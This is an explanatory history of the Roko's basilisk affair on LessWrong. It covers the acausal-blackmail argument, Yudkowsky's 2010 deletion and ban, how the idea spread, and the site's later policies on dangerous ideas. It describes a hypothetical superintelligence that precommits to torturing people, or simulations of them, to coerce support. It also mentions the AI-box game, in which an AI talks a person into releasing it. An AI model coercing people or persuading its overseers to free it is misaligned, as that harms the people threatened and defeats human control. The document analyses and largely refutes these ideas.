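# LessWrong's rules on dangerous ideas since the Roko's basilisk ban

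## What Roko posted in July 2010 and why Yudkowsky deleted it

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who knew of it and did not do enough to bring it about. A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post within hours and banned further discussion of it. The ban, which lasted until October 2015, made the argument famous, and critics of LessWrong have often cited the affair as evidence that the site's users hold strange beliefs.

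Almost anyone could post on LessWrong, but no other user had Yudkowsky's standing. He had written much of the material that regulars took as their starting point, and he could remove what other people wrote. He also led the research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, into making superintelligent AI safe for humanity. Some LessWrong users gave money to SIAI. Roko, a prolific and respected LessWrong poster, was an SIAI intern that summer.

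The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term information hazard, or infohazard, for the risk of harm from spreading true information, such as the specifications of a dangerous technology. LessWrong users also apply it to ideas that may be false. A basilisk is information said to harm whoever takes it in. That sense of the word goes back to David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", about an image that destroys the minds of people who see it. A commenter under Roko's post noticed its resemblance to the story, and another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk" early in 2011.

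### Roko's argument

Roko used one of Yudkowsky's ideas to argue against another. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. LessWrong users call this proposal CEV.

The other idea came from decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. The wiki that LessWrong shares with the Alignment Forum, a sister site for AI safety research, introduces it through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the academic standard, each player considers only what the choice will cause. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so both defect and get $1. A player following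 this theory would defect even against an exact copy of himself, who is bound to make the same move. Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, takes that link into account. Two copies will either both cooperate and get $10 each or both defect and get $1 each, so they cooperate. They can do this without any contact, provided each knows how the other decides.

Roko saw that the same reasoning seems to allow threats. In the wiki's example, Alice lives now and Bob is an agent that does not exist yet. Bob's program will make him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read the program and is certain that someone will build Bob, so she has a reason to pay even though he has never spoken to her.

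Whether the threat works depends on how Bob makes decisions. If he follows causal decision theory, it fails, because by the time he exists Alice has either paid or not, and punishing her cannot change that. Alice can see this in his code. If he follows timeless decision theory, he treats Alice's accurate model of him as a copy of himself, so his decision and her prediction are linked, and he gets paid because he is the sort of agent that punishes. LessWrong users call this acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts what the threatening agent would do.

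Roko published the argument on 23 July 2010, in a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It concerned how a future AI with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as its goal might treat people who had worried about human extinction. According to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a wiki critical of LessWrong, more than 150,000 people die every day that such an AI does not exist, so it would want people in the past to have hurried its arrival. It could influence them only through their own predictions of what it would do. Roko therefore suggested that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than their entire disposable income. If those donors were long dead, it could punish simulations of them. The article says Yudkowsky held that people should regard such copies as themselves.

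By Roko's logic, ignorance protects people, so his post endangered its readers. The AI gains nothing by threatening someone who has never considered the matter, because that person cannot respond to the threat. Roko pictured a future of "fun and plenty" for people who were ignoring the problem and a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those working on it. He added that anyone who gave more out of fear was even more likely to be a target, presumably because their fear had shown that the threat worked.

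Roko offered worried donors an odd way out, which was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving any winnings to AI research. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, some version of the buyer wins, and Roko thought this would count as keeping the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

The lottery scheme may be one reason people later mistook the post for an appeal for money. RationalWiki's editors compare the argument to Pascal's wager and say it suggests that people should accept certain ideas about AI or pay for its development. Roko was instead criticizing SIAI's plan, arguing that nobody should build an AI guided by CEV if it would torture its own supporters. In comments that *Roko's basilisk* also quotes, he said he wanted to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers",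 meaning people who work to reduce the risk of extinction.

### The main objection

Most commenters on LessWrong rejected the argument, mainly on the grounds that the torture would achieve nothing. Once the AI exists, people have already donated or failed to donate, so torturing them would only use up resources.

That argument is conclusive for an agent that follows causal decision theory. It is weaker for other agents, as Yudkowsky conceded in a 2014 Reddit discussion that the Alignment Forum wiki quotes at length. Most theories that justify cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma do so by giving an agent reason to act in a way that no longer benefits it when it acts, and carrying out an old threat is such an act.

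Yudkowsky's own objection was that people can't know whether a future superintelligence would carry out the threat. A blackmailing AI would do best if people believed the threat and it then saved the resources that the torture would take. For the threat to work on Alice, she has to be able to tell a Bob who would really punish her from a Bob who would only let her think so. In the example she can, because she has his source code. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

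Alice can also refuse. If she is the kind of person who never pays, Bob has nothing to gain from threatening her. The wiki's editors think this is the best general policy. They add that nobody has yet formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium, or shown that theories like Yudkowsky's do give in to blackmail. Yudkowsky noted in the original thread that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI, and the two threats would then give a reader no reason to act either way.

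These points show that the argument was not a danger to a human reader in 2010. They leave a small possibility that a repaired version could work, or that the argument could apply to agents who know each other far better than people can know an AI. Yudkowsky's case for deletion depends partly on that possibility.

### The reply and the deletion notice

Yudkowsky replied to Roko in the thread, partly in capital letters, and called him an idiot. He told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to follow through on the blackmail. He wrote that the obvious answer was to "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail", but that nobody had yet proved this formally.

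Yudkowsky then announced that he was banning the post because it would give people "horrible nightmares" and give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone foolish enough to think about them in sufficient detail. He qualified the second reason, saying he doubted that anyone so foolish knew enough detail and was unsure whether he did himself.

The post and its comments were gone within four hours. In the notice that *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that the original version had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He said this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case", and promised to remove any further comments on the topic. The notice does not mention blackmail by superintelligences. The closest it comes is a general warning that with enough "time, effort, knowledge, and stupidity"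 it is possible to hurt people.

Outsiders can check, at least roughly, the part of Yudkowsky's case about readers' distress. Roko reported in the post that one person at SIAI had suffered "terrible nightmares" over the idea. But that person had encountered it before the post appeared, and RationalWiki's editors write that people at SIAI were already discussing something like it. Yudkowsky did not identify any of the readers he had in mind. In December 2010, Roko wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas", and distressed LessWrong readers later emailed RationalWiki's editors for help.

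A 2016 survey asked past and present LessWrong users whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of those who answered, 8.8% said yes, 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 79.4% said no. The respondents had selected themselves and were answering after six years of publicity, so the figures cannot measure the post's effect in July 2010. Still, they make it hard to dismiss the distress as an invention.

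### Yudkowsky's account in 2014

Four years later, Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had been foolish to yell at Roko. He said he had been indignant that Roko, believing he had found a thought that would cause future AIs to torture whoever had it, promptly posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky denied ever believing that an AI guided by CEV would behave that way. He wrote that he had skipped that part and considered the whole class of similar scenarios, and that he deleted the post "because I was afraid some unknown variant of it might" present a real hazard. Since nobody stood to gain from exposure to the idea, he argued, "its probability of being true was irrelevant".

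Yudkowsky's 2010 comment supports his later account of his view on CEV. In the comment, the blackmailers are "distant superintelligences", and he expected a Friendly AI, his term for one that people can trust with their interests, to cancel the effect of blackmail. He would hardly have expected that if he had thought Roko was right. His later claim that discussion had no benefit also resembles a point he made in 2010, when he wrote that any acausal trade worth making should be left to a Friendly AI. Both times, he was arguing for caution about a danger he could not demonstrate.

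Yudkowsky's 2010 and 2014 accounts differ over where the danger lay. In 2010 he told readers that Roko had just done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things", and called it "a genuinely dangerous thought". Most people would take that as a judgment of the post itself. In 2014 he said that the post was harmless and that the danger lay in related ideas not yet known. He explained that he had left out the disclaimers because he had no idea how widely the comment would be read. This is believable for something written in anger, but by 2014 he had faced years of criticism and had good reason to prefer the milder reading.

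In the 2014 passages that the Alignment Forum wiki reproduces, Yudkowsky also no longer mentions distress as a reason, though it was the first reason in his 2010 comment and almost the only one in his deletion notice. He writes in 2014 that, as far as he knows, "nobody has actually been bitten by it". He may have meant only that no AI has successfully blackmailed anyone. If he meant harm of every kind, he was contradicting his own notice.

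### The reasoning as a rule

Yudkowsky's reasoning comes down to a comparison of expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that an idea does harm and *H* the size of the harm. Let *B* be the benefit of discussing the idea and *C* the cost of deleting it. A moderator should then delete when

*p* × *H* > *B* + *C*

The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, purely as an illustration.

| Case | *p* | *H* | *p* × *H* | *B* + *C* | Delete? |
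|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some benefit, some cost | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | No |
| No benefit, no cost | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| No benefit, no cost, harm far less likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | Yes |

In the top row, the moderator should delete an idea only if the probability of harm is above 5 in 1,000. When *B* and *C* are both zero, the threshold is also zero, so the moderator should delete any idea with a non-zero chance of doing harm. This is why Yudkowsky could call the probability irrelevant. The inference is sound, but it would also justify deleting many ideas besides Roko's, since few have no chance of hurting anyone. The case for deletion depends on whether the moderator was right to set both *B* and *C* to zero.

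Public discussion of Roko's post seems to have had some benefit, and deleting it some cost. CEV was still under discussion as SIAI's plan in 2010, and Roko had offered a criticism of it. If he was right, SIAI needed to know. If he was wrong, working out why would teach something about timeless decision theory, which would be a worse theory if it left its followers open to blackmail. Yudkowsky could answer that specialists might do this work in private, and he later argued that experts should not publish even refutations of a hazardous idea. That reduces the benefit of public discussion but doesn't eliminate it. After the deletion, Roko left the site and took down everything he had written there, and the ban spread the idea it was meant to contain. Yudkowsky says he did not foresee the publicity, but he could have foreseen that shouting at a respected contributor and deleting his post might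 drive him away.

A very large *H* leads to the same result. When a commenter suggested that even one in a billion was too high a probability for the AI he had described, Roko replied that 10<sup>50</sup> lives were at stake. The product is 10<sup>41</sup> lives, which no ordinary benefit of discussion can outweigh. But just as many lives could be lost if suppressing a criticism leaves a real flaw in the design of a superintelligence. With stakes of that size on both sides of the rule, the comparison no longer gives an answer.

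Readers' distress, the reason Yudkowsky left out in 2014, is a stronger argument for deletion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four readers are nearly certain to suffer three units of distress each. The expected harm is about 12, well above the 5 in the top row, so the moderator should delete the post even after fairly counting the benefit and the drawbacks. This argument doesn't depend on the existence of an unknown variant. It assumes that only deletion could spare those readers, though a warning at the head of the post might have spared most of them with far fewer drawbacks.

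## How the ban was enforced and why the idea spread

Yudkowsky had promised in his deletion notice to remove any further comments on the topic, and he and LessWrong's other moderators did so on and off until 2015. According to *Roko's basilisk*, these sweeps left pages full of "comment deleted". Most of the discussion they removed consisted of arguments against the basilisk.

The ban covered the argument itself, but users could still complain about the ban. In December 2010 they filled long threads with attacks on Yudkowsky, which he did not delete. According to a reply in *All of waitingforgodel's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's page of comments by a user who fought the ban, the site did not censor "arbitrarily great levels of harmful stupidity or hostility toward the hosts". Users dealt with such comments through ordinary downvoting.

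This line was hard for users to see. The December deletions were in a thread about careers in research, and a reader who came to it later found "big holes" and could not work out what had been deleted or why. Authors did not always know that their own comments had been deleted. One learned that a long comment was gone only because someone else mentioned it, and wrote that the lack of replies would otherwise have looked like lack of interest. Nobody outside the moderating team seems to have known how much had been deleted. One user believed that the moderators had only ever deleted Roko's post and a few comments, while another had spoken in July of hundreds of deleted articles.

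Yudkowsky also announced, as moderator, that he would treat reposting deleted comments as hostile behavior and ask anyone who did it to leave. A user objected that this seemed to forbid reposting a comment even after its author had removed the forbidden part.

People kept referring to the argument without describing it. They called it "the Forbidden Post" or "the banned topic", and some wrote posts that discussed it indirectly. RationalWiki cites one from May 2011 titled "The Aliens have Landed!".

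Roko widened the gap in the record when he left and took down his old posts, which also made other people's comments under them unavailable. A user in LessWrong's July 2010 open thread quoted a complaint that this was "harmful for the blog" and replied that the phrase better described Yudkowsky's deletion. Roko later came to agree with the ban. He returned in December as "Formallyknownasroko" and wrote that his post should not be public. He argued that the issue was therefore an author's right to retract his work, not censorship. The user waitingforgodel pointed out that someone else had written the comment then in dispute and had not known it was removed.

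### Readers' reactions

In the July open thread, users who had missed the post tried to find out what it said. One user who had pieced the argument together posted a warning, telling readers that curiosity was distorting their judgment and that they should stop reading even if they felt left out. The warning ended with a line in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places. The decoded line read, "No really stop looking. Curiosity resistance fail."

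Other users were angry. One, who had not yet read the post, announced that he had a backup of it and everything else on LessWrong, including deleted comments, and asked, "Are you going to assassinate me now?" He thought that people could use the fear of even slightly raising the chance of an AI disaster to excuse almost anything. Another user argued that the deletion was bad for safety even on Yudkowsky's own terms, because it made the community look like "paranoid nutjobs" and made it harder to get its warnings across.

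By December readers were split over the ban, including those who had read Roko's post. In the comments on waitingforgodel's post *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, one person who had never seen the argument was pleased about the ban and resented anyone who made him more likely to see it. Several commenters who had seen the argument wished they had not, and others found it merely silly.

One commenter dismissed the argument in July but later suffered "severe mental trauma" when they read that Yudkowsky had censored the post and saw how seriously other people took it. In this case the ban caused the harm it was meant to prevent, though the commenter attributed much of the distress to existing anxiety and depression, with isolation as the main cause.

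The same thread contains evidence on the other side, though it comes from Yudkowsky himself. He wrote that he knew of at least two reports of people with obsessive-compulsive tendencies who were immediately tormented by the idea, and he compared posting it to posting a video that gives vulnerable people epileptic fits. Another user replied that the right response was a warning label and a recommendation of therapy, not censorship. In a later comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he had removed the post "strictly to protect readers" but had not realized at the time that it could do immediate damage to unusually vulnerable ones. This is hard to reconcile with his deletion notice, which gave psychological damage to readers as the reason, unless by "at the time" he meant when he wrote his first angry reply a few hours earlier.

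### The waitingforgodel threat

These comments responded to a post by waitingforgodel, which RationalWiki's editors date to 10 December 2010. Seven weeks before the post, he had vowed to increase existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or its prospects) by 0.0001% whenever the moderators censored a post or comment. In the post, he said that Yudkowsky had deleted something earlier that day and that he himself had carried out the threat 20 minutes later.

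He planned to promote a simple law by email, and possibly by phone. American conservatives would find the law easy to support, and he believed it would badly damage the chances of the first superintelligent AI being a Friendly one. He would send another message each time a post was deleted. He was also working on a website that would show posts as they disappeared from LessWrong.

He denied that this was blackmail. He said he was changing the consequences of breaking a rule for Yudkowsky, just as a government does for drivers when it fines them $100 for not wearing a seat belt. A commenter replied that the fine is proportionate to the offense, falls on the offender, and is set by legislators who answer to voters. The threat, the commenter said, put everyone on Earth at risk over a forum comment, on the authority of one user whom nobody could vote out.

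The figure of 0.0001% rested on a mistake. waitingforgodel had chosen it to cancel Yudkowsky's motive, since he remembered Yudkowsky claiming that the deletion reduced existential risk by about that much. When a commenter asked for the source, waitingforgodel checked his copies of the deleted thread and conceded that he had been thinking of someone else's comment and that Yudkowsky had given no number.

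Commenters worked out what the threat would mean if it did what he said. An increase of 0.0001% is one chance in a million, and they took the world's population to be 6.79 billion:

6,790,000,000 × 0.000001 = 6,790 expected deaths

(One of them described this as multiplying the population by .0001, which omits the percent sign and would give 679,000.) They considered 6,790 a minimum because it leaves out everyone who would never be born after an extinction.

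The arithmetic is right, but the one-in-a-million risk it assumes is very doubtful. Another commenter noted that if one person in six thousand did the same thing, humanity would be doomed, because about 1.1 million people each adding a one-in-a-million risk would bring the total above 100%. That commenter estimated the risk from a few emails to a blogger at 10<sup>-15</sup> or less, which makes the expected toll at most about seven millionths of one death. Most people in the thread still condemned waitingforgodel, since he apparently believed the larger number when he acted.

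Yudkowsky did not yield. By waitingforgodel's account, Yudkowsky thought the only correct response was to ignore the 0.0001%, just as he had told Roko's readers to ignore blackmail by superintelligences. The answer in the thread was that the Singularity Institute "does not negotiate with terrorists". Yudkowsky left the post up but moved it to a less prominent section. Other users downvoted waitingforgodel until his karma, the score that LessWrong members give one another, reached zero, and the software then let him comment only once every ten minutes.

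The threat also lost waitingforgodel allies. Several people who thought the ban was wrong told him he had given up the moral high ground. One asked why he didn't instead show the basilisk to more people each time Yudkowsky deleted something. waitingforgodel replied that he saw a 5% chance that Yudkowsky had censored the material for publicity, in which case spreading it would give Yudkowsky what he wanted.

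### How the argument reached the public

The argument spread slowly outside LessWrong at first. RationalWiki mentioned it in an article about LessWrong when, according to its editors, hardly anyone else on the internet was discussing it. Distressed readers who found the mention wrote to the editors for help, and the editors responded with a separate article on the argument. They don't give dates for the mention or the separate article, but they report that the name "Roko's basilisk" began to trend on Google only in late 2012, more than two years after the ban began.

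On 25 July 2012 the technology site BetaBeat published an article by Nitasha Tiku about New York's rationalists, who were still reluctant to discuss the basilisk aloud. When users discussed the news coverage on LessWrong, the moderators deleted part of that discussion too. The science fiction writer Charles Stross wrote about the basilisk argument on his blog on 23 February 2013.

Around the start of 2013, two and a half years after Roko's post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored Reddit thread for LessWrong users. He finally joined a discussion of the basilisk there, while the subject remained banned on LessWrong. He still withheld some of his arguments as too dangerous to publish, and he tried unsuccessfully to give the idea a cruder name.

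Roko's basilisk reached its largest audiences in 2014. *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" on 17 July. In November the webcomic *xkcd* published a strip about the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player plays an AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it. The text that appears when a reader hovers over the strip mentioned Roko's basilisk. LessWrong users were discussing the strip by 21 November.

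The ban ended on 5 October 2015, when a post on LessWrong introduced a new wiki page about the basilisk and told users they could direct people to it. Moderators could still delete particularly low-quality discussions. *Roko's basilisk* attributes the change to overwhelming outside knowledge of the argument. The user who announced it blamed much of the affair's reputation on the site's own moderation. LessWrong's members had had little chance to explain what they thought, so outsiders had pieced the story together from rumors and partial logs.

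### Why the ban backfired

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress information makes it spread more widely. It is named after Barbra Streisand, who sued over a photograph of her house. The argument became famous after the ban, but that alone does not show that the effect occurred here, because the idea is lurid and might have become famous anyway. Television and fiction writers have since used it often.

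Roko's post would probably have sunk into obscurity if it had not been deleted. RationalWiki's editors write that users had often posted silly extrapolations of LessWrong's ideas and that almost all of these were downvoted out of sight, and Roko's commenters had mostly rejected his argument already. Carl Shulman, an SIAI researcher whose work Roko had drawn on, thought in December 2010 that the deletion had led more people to read and think about the argument than would have otherwise. Shulman was not hostile to Yudkowsky and considered the motive for the deletion benign.

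Curiosity partly explains why the idea spread. One commenter under *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* went looking for it "right after I heard about the commotion" and was disappointed. Roko compared the desire to know to the "imp of the perverse", Edgar Allan Poe's name for the urge to do what one knows one should not. He wrote that people who had not seen the post craved it and that people who had seen it wished they could forget it. He counted this craving among the post's harms, although the deletion had done much to create it. Some people resisted, including a commenter who had begun asking what the basilisk was but dropped the question after several others advised it.

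Deleting the post also gave readers a reason to take it seriously, since people rarely go to such trouble over an idea they think is worthless. The signal was unusually strong because Yudkowsky worked on superintelligence, and readers had reason to think he could see a danger that they could not. The reader whose distress began with the censorship was responding to this signal. Another commenter, who considered the threat extremely unlikely, took it somewhat more seriously after someone better informed told them that subtler versions might work. By 2013, some commenters on Stross's blog apparently believed that Roko had uncovered MIRI's secret motive. They were wrong, but the deletion gave them much more reason for suspicion than a public refutation would have.

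The third cause people usually suggest is resentment, for which the evidence is more mixed. Resentment kept the subject alive on LessWrong, where waitingforgodel's protest drew well over a hundred comments from which newcomers could learn that there was something to look for. But it did not at first lead to mass copying. In July 2010 a user contrasted LessWrong with Digg, a news site whose members had flooded it with an encryption key after its managers tried to remove the key. The user thought nothing similar had happened on LessWrong probably because the people who had read Roko's post agreed that it was dangerous.

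The RationalWiki article had a more direct cause. Frightened readers, the people Yudkowsky had meant to protect, wanted someone to explain why the argument was wrong. The original comments, which contained good refutations, were gone, and LessWrong would not host new ones. RationalWiki supplied refutations, and its article gave the argument a permanent public page that became one of the main sources of its fame.

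### Deletions that nobody notices

None of this shows that deletion usually backfires. If moderators across the internet made 1,000 deletions and ten turned into scandals, outsiders would hear only about those ten. Every deletion they knew of would have failed, even though 99% had succeeded.

A LessWrong user raised this objection in October 2015, under the post that announced the end of the ban. On Reddit, whose code LessWrong had adapted, moderators can remove a comment without telling its author, who still sees it. The user said that a bot on Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed, and concluded that the Streisand effect is "false". Another user doubted that active and reasonably bright people would fail to notice that nobody was answering them. LessWrong's own history gives the objection some support, since at least one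 author in December 2010 had not noticed a deletion. But the effect depends on people finding out, so successful silent deletions don't disprove it. Yudkowsky had made sure people would find out by shouting at a well-known contributor in capital letters and then posting a notice.

In December 2010 Yudkowsky called the attempt at censorship "botched" and wrote that he should have sent Roko a private message asking him to take the post down without explanation. Roko replied that he would have done it. A private request would have avoided the outburst and the notice, which gave people most of their reason to suspect a secret. But people had already read the post, and some of them would have wondered why a prominent user's work had disappeared overnight.

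## The rules on hazardous ideas that LessWrong adopted afterwards

For more than two years after deleting Roko's post, Yudkowsky moderated LessWrong largely by unwritten rules. He began writing them down at the end of 2012, after an incident unrelated to the basilisk. A user had published a post that seemed to advocate violence against specific, real people. The user withdrew it after others objected, but Yudkowsky proposed a rule for any similar posts in the future.

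### The proposal on violence

The proposal allowed the site's admins to delete any post or comment that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable real people or groups. They could also delete replies that gave enough information to picture the violence. The rule exempted aliens and hypothetical people, such as those in trolley problems. A broader clause covered breaking any law that the authorities enforce against middle-class people, which would include laws against kidnapping but not those against smoking marijuana.

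The admins alone would decide, and the proposal included no appeal process. Yudkowsky asked users only to point out consequences he had overlooked, not to vote, reasoning that they were not accountable for how LessWrong looked.

Yudkowsky's replies to questions showed roughly what he would allow. Users could still discuss the old objection that utilitarianism would have people rob banks and give the money to charity, but they could not point out a bank in Missouri that looked easy to rob. When someone asked about compelling an AI researcher "by all means necessary" to keep research from the military, he said he would delete that too.

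His two main reasons were that talking about violence makes it more likely and that it makes LessWrong look bad. The second mattered a lot to him because critics kept claiming that SIAI's ideas ought to encourage attacks on AI researchers. With a written rule, he could answer that LessWrong deleted such talk.

Yudkowsky also argued that discussing a proposed crime could do no good. If the crime were a good idea, announcing it on the internet would still do more harm than good, and if it were a bad idea, discussing it would promote it. Like his argument about the basilisk, this assumes that discussion has no benefit. A commenter pointed out that people discuss a plan because they do not know whether it is good or bad. Yudkowsky's two cases also leave out someone who is considering an attack and whom other users would talk out of it.

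Other users doubted that deletion would help the site's reputation. One imagined a blogger whose views seem vaguely antisemitic and who finds a comment calling for the murder of Jews. The user argued that the blogger would look better leaving the comment up and explaining why it is wrong than silently removing it. Another user argued that a forum that starts deleting posts seems to endorse the ones it keeps.

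A third objection concerned unjust laws. A user asked what the rule would have covered 50, 100 and 250 years ago. Someone defended the rule by saying that an abolitionist group would have been right to stop a member from standing in the town square and shouting plans to free slaves. The reply was that arguing for the morality of freeing slaves, even by force, would not have been foolish. Yudkowsky's rule blurred the distinction between plans and moral arguments by covering people who merely "asked about" a crime.

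In a later discussion of moderation, a user referred to the rule against advocating violence as one the site already had.

### The deletion policy

Soon after making the proposal, Yudkowsky wrote up his other informal rules as the deletion policy on the LessWrong wiki. It covered spam, harassment, posting personal information, prolific trolls and the people who kept answering them. It also had separate entries for information hazards and for topics that the moderators had asked people to stop discussing.

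The policy left each decision to the moderators and did not oblige them to delete anything. It seems to have included no way to appeal. Users found that authors could still see their own deleted comments on their user pages. One user asked the moderators to send authors a copy as well. A man who had sent such copies for a large Reddit forum warned that the work had become too much for him, and another user suggested automating it.

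Commenters quoted the information-hazard entry as excluding "mental health reasons". This exclusion is surprising because readers' distress was one of the two reasons Yudkowsky gave in 2010 for banning Roko's post. Under this wording, the entry could cover Roko's basilisk only if the argument was dangerous in some other way. One user thought this was intended. He wrote that a true basilisk would be more than a risk to mental health, and he doubted that anyone had found one.

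The policy illustrated the danger with an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* whose flashing lights had sent 685 children to hospital. According to the policy, most of them had seen the flashes in news reports about the episode. Commenters challenged this with an account in which 618 children had reached hospital by 7:30 that evening, before the news reports. If both figures are right, the reports can account for at most 67 of the 685 cases, or about 10%. The same account attributed much of the incident to mass hysteria. Yudkowsky said he would try to remember to correct the page.

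The error matters because the example seemed to show that repeating a hazard can do more harm than the original, which would justify deleting discussion of a post along with the post itself. If the cause was mass hysteria, the example would instead suggest that public alarm can make people ill.

The other entry said that LessWrong was about rationality and that side conversations were usually harmless. If moderators asked people to stop discussing "some other topic instead of rationality" and they carried on, the moderators could delete posts, comments or whole threads. A user replied that this covered the basilisk and made the other entries "more or less redundant". Moderators could ask people to stop discussing any topic, so they would never need to show that it was an information hazard.

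The same user rather liked the result, since a rule that amounts to "Eliezer says so" is at least clear, and people can accept it without agreeing that Roko's post was dangerous. Someone else answered that Yudkowsky was trying to give more of a reason than that. He was for most of the policy, but the entry's stated reason fitted the basilisk badly. Roko's argument was about decision theory, one of the site's main subjects, so discussing it was hardly off topic.

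### The site guide of 2019

By 2019 a new team was running the site, which had been rebuilt as LessWrong 2.0. In a guide published on 31 May that year, the team welcomed posts on practically any topic. Posts outside the site's main interests would count as personal blog posts, which the homepage does not show by default.

A footnote to the guide said that the team would remove obvious cases such as spam and criminal activity and, within narrow limits, anything that posed a serious threat to the site's "long-term values, mission and culture". When a user asked what this meant, a moderator said that the team had discussed some kinds of post but had not settled where to draw the line, and that removing one would be extremely rare and "a very big deal". The team had decided against promising never to delete anything because it could imagine cases in which it would regret the promise. The moderator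 acknowledged that this limited how far people should trust the team.

This clause leaves about as much room for interpretation as the entry on forbidden topics did. The treatment of a post's text changed more. One user wanted the team to distinguish between destroying a post and hiding it from everyone but its author, because otherwise people would have to keep backups of anything they had worked hard on. The moderator replied that in most cases the team could probably make a post "unlisted" instead. An unlisted post stays online and people can still discuss it, but they need a link from elsewhere to find it.

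Unlisting works well for a post that might embarrass the site, since newcomers will not come across it. It does little about dangerous instructions, because anyone with the link can still read and copy them. In extreme cases, according to LessWrong's FAQ, the team will probably move a post back to its author's drafts, which hides it from the public but lets the author keep the text. The author of a deleted comment automatically receives its text in a private message, much as the user had asked in 2012.

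Moderators also explain themselves more than they did in 2010. When they delete a comment, they usually leave a public notice with a reason. They can remove a whole thread without a trace, but they usually send the author a reason privately. A public log of deletions and bans provides a further check on moderators. LessWrong's *LW Moderation* lists a June 2018 announcement of the log.

### The CDC post

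In March 2020, a user asked Ben Pace, a LessWrong admin, to delete a post they considered an information hazard. The post criticized the US Centers for Disease Control's (CDC) response to the coronavirus. Pace refused and published his reasons in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies*.

Pace used "infohazard" loosely, to mean any damaging information, including an argument with a false conclusion. LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, the page that collects posts on the subject, follows Bostrom in restricting the term to true information. Pace's example was his home address, which he sometimes listed on public Facebook events. Listing it helps burglars, but it also lets his friends find the party. Calling something an infohazard is therefore not enough to decide whether to share it, because the harm must be weighed against the benefit.

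He knew of only two kinds of information that people working on catastrophic biological risks agreed should be suppressed. The first was designs, even rough ones, for pathogens that could kill millions of people. The second was information about weaknesses in systems that adversaries could currently attack.

If someone posted a best guess at how to build a pathogen that could kill 1% or more of the world's population, Pace would first move the post back to drafts. He would then talk to the author, urge careful thought, and put the author in touch with people who had studied the problem. He expected the author might have reasonable disagreements. If the author seemed indifferent to the damage, Pace would keep the material off LessWrong permanently. The author could still publish it elsewhere, but LessWrong's pages rank high in search results, and Pace did not want to make the material easy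 to find. Yudkowsky later wished he had taken a similar approach with Roko by sending him a private message.

Pace then described how criticism of the CDC might kill people. The post, or one like it, could go viral and convince the public that the agency was incompetent. If the CDC later recommended a mass quarantine, people might ignore the spirit of it and die. Pace accepted that this would be severe but wrote that "it isn't an existential catastrophe". He expected the virus to kill more than a million people and thought it very unlikely to kill even 2% of humanity. He considered one exception, a world in which recovering from the disease gave no immunity, but even there he could not tell whether criticizing the CDC would help or hurt.

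He set the existential threshold so high because he thought the truth has unforeseeable consequences, so moderators should not silence people merely because they expect a bad result. He cited Bostrom for an exception when human survival is at stake. Below that threshold, he counted benefits that Yudkowsky's reasoning had left out. He argued that readers needed to know when they could rely on the CDC and when they had to judge for themselves. His own household was meeting that day to decide whether it could still use Uber and accept packages. He also argued that institutions are easiest to change during a crisis, and that a better CDC might matter more in a future pandemic that threatened everyone.

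Pace did not always hold to the threshold. He would have removed a design for a pathogen that would kill 1% of the world's population, which in 2020 meant about 78 million people but not human extinction. He also imagined taking down articles that told people under mass quarantine how to escape and meet others, which falls even further short of extinction. Both the pathogen design and the escape guide tell people how to do the dangerous thing, whereas the CDC post could do harm only by changing what readers thought of an institution.

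Pace later added a note doubting the quarantine example. People who advise others to break quarantine often do so because they distrust the government, and some had held protests for that reason. Removing their advice could therefore remove political criticism, which he was defending. He said he would need to think more before stating a rule with confidence.

A user who had repeatedly criticized the CDC post replied that Pace had answered the wrong complaint. The objection was that the post contained factual errors and told people who knew nothing about the disease to stop listening to the CDC. Another user had taken the complaint to be that the post's criticism of the CDC was true but would do harm. The first complaint calls for correcting the post. Only the second raises the question of suppressing information, and Pace answered that question well.

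### Restraint by authors in AI research

Pace's two classes come from biology, where he could cite a consensus. Deciding what authors should withhold is harder in AI research, because work meant to make AI safer can also help people build more powerful systems. Pace wrote that the LessWrong team had thought about tools for publishing in stages, so that a small group could vet an idea before everyone saw it, but the site's FAQ describes no such system.

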